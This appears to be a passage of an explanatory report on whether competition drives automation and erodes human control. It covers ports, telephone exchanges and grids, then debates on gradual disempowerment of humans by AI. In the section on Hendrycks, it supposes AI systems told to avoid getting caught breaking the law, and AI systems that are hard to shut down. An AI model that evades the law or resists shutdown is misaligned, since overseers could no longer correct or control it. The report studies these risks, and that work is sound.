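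Unions have slowed automation in the United States, and they have done so by contract. The agreement for dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts runs until September 2030. It bars fully automated equipment and requires terminals that bring in new semi-automated cranes to take on more dockworkers. On the West Coast, a separate agreement has let employers automate since 2008. The country's three fully automated terminals are all there, in Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to CBS News. (By the International Transport Forum's stricter definition, no terminal anywhere was fully automated in 2021, because people still helped to operate the cranes that unload ships.)

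East and Gulf Coast ports still make up 15 of the 20 largest US container ports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud*. This is only weak evidence that automation hasn't given California's ports a decisive advantage, because a ship from Hamburg won't go to Los Angeles to unload faster. A better test would track whether conventional terminals lose cargo after a neighbouring terminal automates.

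The International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation* recommends that ports give more attention to flexible working arrangements, such as pools of dockworkers that several terminals share. As ships get larger, they bring more cargo at once and leave quiet days in between. A terminal can call in fewer workers on those days, but it still has to pay for its machines.

### The telephone exchange

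The American telephone company AT&T automated one of the country's most common jobs when it had few direct rivals. In a manual exchange, an operator answered each caller, asked for a number and connected the two lines with a cord. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) examines why AT&T took nearly a century to replace operators with mechanical switches. Inventors developed the switches in the 1880s. AT&T began to install them only in the late 1910s, even though operators at one time made up more than half of its workforce.

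Feigenbaum and Gross's main explanation is that the operator's work was tied to almost everything else AT&T did. The operator who connected a call could also note its length for the bill or tell the caller that a line was out of order. Without operators, customers needed telephones with dials and had to learn to use them, and the company needed new ways to number lines and charge for calls. AT&T had to adapt both its organisation and the switches before they would work together. General Motors had a similar problem when it put robots into factories without changing how the factories worked.

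Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. One likely reason is that the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of customers. A village exchange with 100 telephones has 4,950 possible pairs of callers, and a city with 10,000 telephones has almost 50 million. One operator can reach every socket on a village switchboard, but a city needs many exchanges, and a call between two of them takes two operators. Feigenbaum and Gross found that switches spread further as the technology improved and service areas grew.

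*Answering the Call of Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, reports that AT&T replaced operators with machines in more than half of the American telephone network between 1920 and 1940, eliminating most of these jobs. AT&T had little competition, yet it put machines in charge of an essential service, and nobody approved each call any more. We can't tell whether a rival would have made AT&T move faster, but competition didn't make American flour mills switch to steam quickly.

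### Electricity and water

Electricity grids also rely on machines that act too fast for people to intervene, but because of physics rather than competition. Generators have to supply as much power as customers use at every moment. If lightning hits a line, automatic switches have to disconnect it within a fraction of a second, or the fault may damage equipment and spread. If a large power station fails and the grid's frequency drops too far, other switches cut off whole districts to prevent a wider blackout. Grid companies have used such devices for decades.

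People have more say over slower decisions. Control software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds while operators watch. Other software works out the cheapest mix of power stations for the next few minutes or the next day, and operators can override the result. Operators also decide how to restart a grid after a blackout, which can take hours and rarely goes to plan.

Competition does play a part among the companies that sell power. In much of the United States and Europe, power stations and batteries compete in wholesale markets. A battery's owner makes money by charging it when power is cheap and discharging it when power is expensive. If prices change every five minutes, a program can respond each time, while an owner who decides by hand will miss many of the best prices. This resembles share trading, except that prices change in minutes rather than microseconds and the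 grid operator can still order a battery to stop.

Water systems change more slowly, which leaves more time to correct mistakes. Software switches pumps on and off and adjusts the chlorine dose, but a town usually has hours of supply in its tanks, so an operator who notices a problem can often fix it before it reaches anyone's tap. Most water suppliers are local monopolies, and many are public. They usually automate so that one person can look after several sites and nobody has to attend a pump overnight.

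Regulation keeps people in these control rooms even where a machine could do much of their work. North American reliability standards require grid companies to staff their real-time control desks with certified operators, who have the authority to cut off customers in an emergency. American states license the people who run water treatment plants. Neither a company nor its rivals can save money by leaving such a post empty, however much their software improves. But the rules can't ensure that an operator who has accepted the software's advice for years will notice when it is wrong.

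The table compares the five systems. The entries for AT&T describe the period when it was automating.

| System | Strength of competition | Depth of machine control | Main reason for automating | What happened to those that held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading | Very strong among trading firms | Acts faster than people can intervene | Rivals' speed, which exchange rules reward | They rarely win races, but many still trade and investors pay a wider spread |
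| Container ports | Varies, and weak where cargo is captive | Mostly acts under supervision | Labour costs, lack of space, safety and emissions | No clear loss, and conventional terminals are often at least as productive |
| Telephone exchanges (AT&T) | Weak | Connects calls without supervision | Savings in large markets | Small exchanges kept operators for decades without losing customers to rivals |
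| Electricity grids | None for the wires, strong among generators in many places | Ranges from advice to action within a fraction of a second | Physics for the fastest devices, cost for the rest | Grid companies keep their customers, but slow sellers of power may earn less |
| Water supply | Almost none | Mostly acts under supervision | Savings on staff | They keep their customers and have higher costs |

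## Would competition remove human control in the end?

Machines already make some decisions too fast for people to check, such as which offers to cancel on a stock exchange, but people still decide what companies and governments are trying to achieve. Several writers on AI argue that competition will eventually force companies and governments to hand those decisions to machines too. Whether they are right depends largely on how much an organisation would lose by keeping people in charge, which nobody has measured.

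### The argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of the argument. It has four main premises:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at nearly all work, including management and government.
2. Organisations that keep people in their decisions lose to those that don't.
3. No company or country can hold back alone, because it would only fall behind.
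4. Institutions that no longer need people stop serving them.

If all four are true, people gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state, even if no AI tries to seize power. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or benefits but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse outcome, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

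They argue that AI differs from earlier machines because it could take over almost any mental task. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do, and AI can increasingly do both. Workers who lost one task to a machine could usually move to another, but that won't help if AI can do the new task too.

The claim that institutions would stop serving people assumes that they serve people now because they need them. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and join the army, and companies need people as workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI companies to today's "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. These governments can ignore their citizens more easily because they depend less on taxing them.

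Critch (2021) had told a similar story as fiction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies in nearly every industry adopt software that manages their staff, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, because waiting for people slows them down. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people realise that the companies are using up farmland and drinking water, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

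Critch tells the story several ways, with managers losing their jobs first in one version and engineers in another, but the ending is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading a single company to keep its managers would therefore achieve little unless something also eased the pressure on the others. But the story isn't evidence that companies without the software would fall behind, because every version assumes it.

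*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion by applying evolutionary theory to AI. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as there is variation, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems are likely to meet all three conditions, since companies will use different systems and copy the successful ones. Hendrycks imagines that some companies tell their AI never to break the law, while others tell it not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of AI has more options, so he expects it to do better and spread.

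Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation. In its simplest form, where each copy is identical to the original, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is a trait, w is the number of copies that a system with that trait leaves, Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average over one generation, and w̄ is the average number of copies. Suppose that half of all AI systems are willing to break the law (z = 1), half are not (z = 0), and companies make 10 percent more copies of the first kind. Its share then grows from 50 to 52.4 percent in one generation and to 87 percent in twenty. If companies make only 1 percent more copies of it, its share after twenty generations is 55 percent.

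Hendrycks's three conditions therefore don't determine which trait spreads or how fast. If fines and lost customers make the lawbreaking AI less profitable, companies will copy the law-abiding one instead. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and in that case selection favoured what users wanted. People abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as its rival, Chrome.

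However, some AI traits could spread without anyone wanting them. Hendrycks points out that a company is more likely to shut down an AI that is easy to switch off than one that is tied into its daily operations. After many such decisions, the systems still running would tend to be those that are hard to remove.

### What does it cost to keep people in charge?

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, possibly enough to put them out of business. They don't estimate how large the disadvantage would be, which must depend on which decisions people still make.

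Keeping a few people at the top of a company would cost very little. Suppose a company with costs of $10 billion a year spends $10 million of that on a board and senior managers, and a rival has none. The company's costs are then 0.1 percent higher than its rival's. Even if buyers switch readily between suppliers (an elasticity of 4, as in the earlier example of a cost-saving machine), the company will sell only about 0.4 percent fewer goods than its rival, which is too small a difference to drive it out of the market.

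Delay could cost a company much more than the pay of the people making its decisions. A lender whose staff take a day to approve each loan may lose many of its customers to one whose software answers in a second. A company whose board has to approve every price change will react too slowly. Competition therefore seems much more likely to remove people from fast, routine decisions than from decisions about a company's plans for the next five years.

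Human oversight could also become a greater competitive disadvantage. The programmers whom Demirer and colleagues studied still had to check the code that AI wrote, which limited how much finished software they released. If AI could check code as well as programmers can, a company that still insisted on human review would fall well behind one that didn't. At present, though, a company that dropped human review could end up selling software that doesn't work.

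Part of the disadvantage comes from the law. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers must follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security when they employ people, but few comparable rules when they use AI. Governments could narrow that gap by taxing AI or taxing labour less. Another part could come from expectations. If students think AI will soon do accounting, fewer will train as accountants, and companies that want human accountants will struggle to find them.

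*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique to which several of the paper's authors replied, questions whether competition would outweigh people's interest in keeping control. An investor can let AI run a business without supervision and still own it and collect the profits, so competition may force her to delegate the work but gives her no reason to give the business away. The critic asks for concrete cases in which companies would have a strong incentive to do something disastrous for people, such as stopping food production, and for some estimate of how strong that incentive would be.

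This objection separates handing over decisions, which might make a company more competitive, from handing over the profits, which would not. Kulveit and colleagues tend to treat the two together. The objection doesn't show that people would keep control, though, because an owner who understands nothing about her business may be unable to direct it.

### Would owners, customers and governments keep their power?

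Much of the dispute about whether institutions would stop serving people depends on whether AI is "aligned", meaning roughly that it does what the people responsible for it want. The critic thinks that people with aligned AI would have several ways to keep control.

If AI did all the work, wages would disappear, but shareholders, who are people, would still receive the profits. Their AI could invest the money as well as any rival's AI could. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it and share it out.

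Kulveit replied that this makes people depend much more on the state, because shares have value only while the state enforces property rights. A co-author added that someone who loses their savings today can keep working, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If nobody earned wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Most people in the United States and Canada also had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were privately owned. Another commenter pointed out that the same restrictions apply to AI systems. That would leave wealth with a small group of people rather than with machines.

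Customers might also restrain companies, since people with money decide what sells, but Kulveit argues that AI will influence what customers want if it produces most of what they read and watch. He notes that anonymous social media accounts run by people with little money can influence someone as rich as Elon Musk. The critic answered that people would own the AI that produces this material. This did not reassure the co-author, because a company that makes money from clickbait will produce more of it whether or not people own its shares.

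The critic's third defence is government. A few countries and companies lead in AI, so only a small number of leaders would have to agree to stop something that threatened them all, and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. Kulveit replied that leaders can lose their real power and keep their titles. The British tax authority, for example, still collects money in the king's name, although he no longer decides how to spend it. But another commenter objected that English kings had their power taken by force. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II was overthrown. This weakens Kulveit's example, because it looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

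A stronger reply is that leaders may see the danger and still not agree. One of the paper's authors suggested that some would let AI take over in a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then. Others might want to cooperate but disagree about how to divide the gains. Companies might know how to build aligned AI and choose not to, because a less safe system performs better and their rivals use it.

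In notes the critic calls very rough, the critic guesses that all people losing power despite AI being aligned is about ten times less likely than either a small group seizing most power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. The critic also tried to build the strongest opposing case, with about 20 AI companies and customers who prefer flattering AI to truthful AI, and found it more convincing than expected but still unlikely.

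The two sides predict similar outcomes for most people. The critic accepts that a government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to look after them, and that power could end up with a few owners and officials. A nurse with no savings would lose her influence under either view. The two sides disagree mainly about whether those owners and officials would eventually lose their influence too.

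They also disagree about when to act. The critic argues that people could watch a gradual process and respond when they understand it better. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people's ability to respond would weaken in the meantime. For example, a government that supported people who had lost their wages would also gain a new hold over its voters.

### Is full automation inevitable?

Some people believe that competition will lead to full automation, and welcome it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that societies can delay a very useful technology but can't forgo it. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

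Their first piece of evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently, so if one gives up, another will soon succeed. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of producing aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

That makes it hard to prevent an invention, but we can infer little from it about how quickly anyone has to use the invention. AT&T took decades to start installing automatic telephone switches, and most container terminals still have no automated operations.

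Barnett and colleagues also discuss technologies that governments have tried to restrict. They argue that governments could easily limit nuclear power because coal and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the attempt collapsed within five years. Human cloning seems to be an exception, but they point out that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

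Nuclear weapons fit this account less well than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Only nine countries have them, although others, such as Germany and Japan, could almost certainly build them. Those two rely on American protection, so they haven't entirely given up the advantage of having them. But their choice shows that an agreement with an ally can remove the need to copy a rival.

The claim of inevitability is also hard to disprove, because any technology that people haven't adopted may only be delayed. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate AI. A thirty-year delay would matter a great deal to a worker who is 35 today and would give governments time to decide who should own the machines.

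Some people expect any country that rejects AI to fall far behind quickly. Whether that happens depends on how much faster AI makes other countries grow. Suppose two countries start out equally rich, and the one without AI grows by 2 percent a year. If the other grows by 3 percent a year, the country without AI is 18 percent poorer after 20 years. If the other grows by 10 percent, the gap is 78 percent. A country might well accept the first gap to keep people in charge, but probably not the second, especially if its rival spent the extra money on weapons.

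Barnett and colleagues welcome full automation because they expect it to bring great wealth and medical cures that extend billions of lives. They don't explain how people would keep a share of the wealth once nobody needed their work, a problem that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Barnett and colleagues' company also benefits if people believe them, and their essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, rejects their determinism and argues that societies can influence which technologies come first.

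### Can an AI developer hold back alone?

AI developers are a test of the claim that nobody can hold back alone, because some have said publicly that they would stop if their systems became too dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its AI reached the next level of capability.

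In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with a new version. It no longer commits the company to pause when it lacks adequate safeguards if it also lacks a significant lead over its competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic slowed down and the others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic argues that this would make the world less safe.

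Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' help. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

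The old promise may have been weaker than it sounded. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a supporter of the change at Anthropic writes that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The supporter also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer promise.

Anthropic's decision shows that concern about rivals can change a company's safety policy. It doesn't show that Anthropic would have lost its customers if it had paused. The company might be right that it would have, but it also had a financial interest in thinking so, since a pause would have been expensive. Like the Italian firms' plans to buy robots after hearing about their competitors, the decision is evidence that companies feel pressure, but it doesn't show what happens to companies that resist it.

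In September 2026, however, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and shelved a planned release after safety problems with its systems. It did so without waiting for its rivals to stop, so a leading developer can hold back alone, at least for a time.

But OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since a developer can lose customers and face lawsuits if its AI does things it hasn't authorised. A developer may still be happy to sell an AI that obediently replaces managers across the country, because most of the harm from the gradual loss of human influence would fall on people outside the company. Similarly, in the layoff-trap model, most of the sales lost through a firm's layoffs are lost by other firms.

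The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also said in September that the industry should pace its progress. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument in February, since a company that is afraid to slow down alone has good reason to want everyone to slow down together. A developer gives up little by supporting the idea until it has to delay something profitable. A long pause would provide better evidence, because researchers could see whether customers left, rivals caught up, or the company gave up waiting.

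### What can past automation tell us?

We can't infer from past automation whether AI will become better than people at nearly everything. Spinning machines created work for British weavers because no machine could yet weave the extra yarn profitably. If AI can do both the old jobs and the new ones, the weavers' experience is a poor guide to its effects.

There is more evidence on what companies lose by falling behind, but the studies of robots, mills and farms compare producers that were all run by people. They therefore measure what producers lose by having worse machines, not what they lose by keeping human managers. Share trading is a closer case, because a trader who insisted on approving every order could never win a race for speed, although slower firms still do business in the same market.

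Past cases can also show when holding back from automation works. A union contract keeps fully automated equipment out of ports along the American East and Gulf Coasts, and reliability rules keep certified operators in grid control rooms. Each restriction applies to many competitors at once, which supports the view that companies find it easier to hold back together. These cases don't show that countries could do the same, since no authority can enforce such a rule on all of them.

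Rentier states give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. But even an oil-rich government needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about governments that could replace these people too, and no such government has ever existed.

Researchers could test part of the argument now by comparing companies that require a person to approve important decisions with similar companies that have dropped the requirement. They would need to follow both groups for several years, because a company that saves money by removing its managers may not discover its mistakes until later. They would also need to allow for the possibility that the companies that trust AI with important decisions were already well run.
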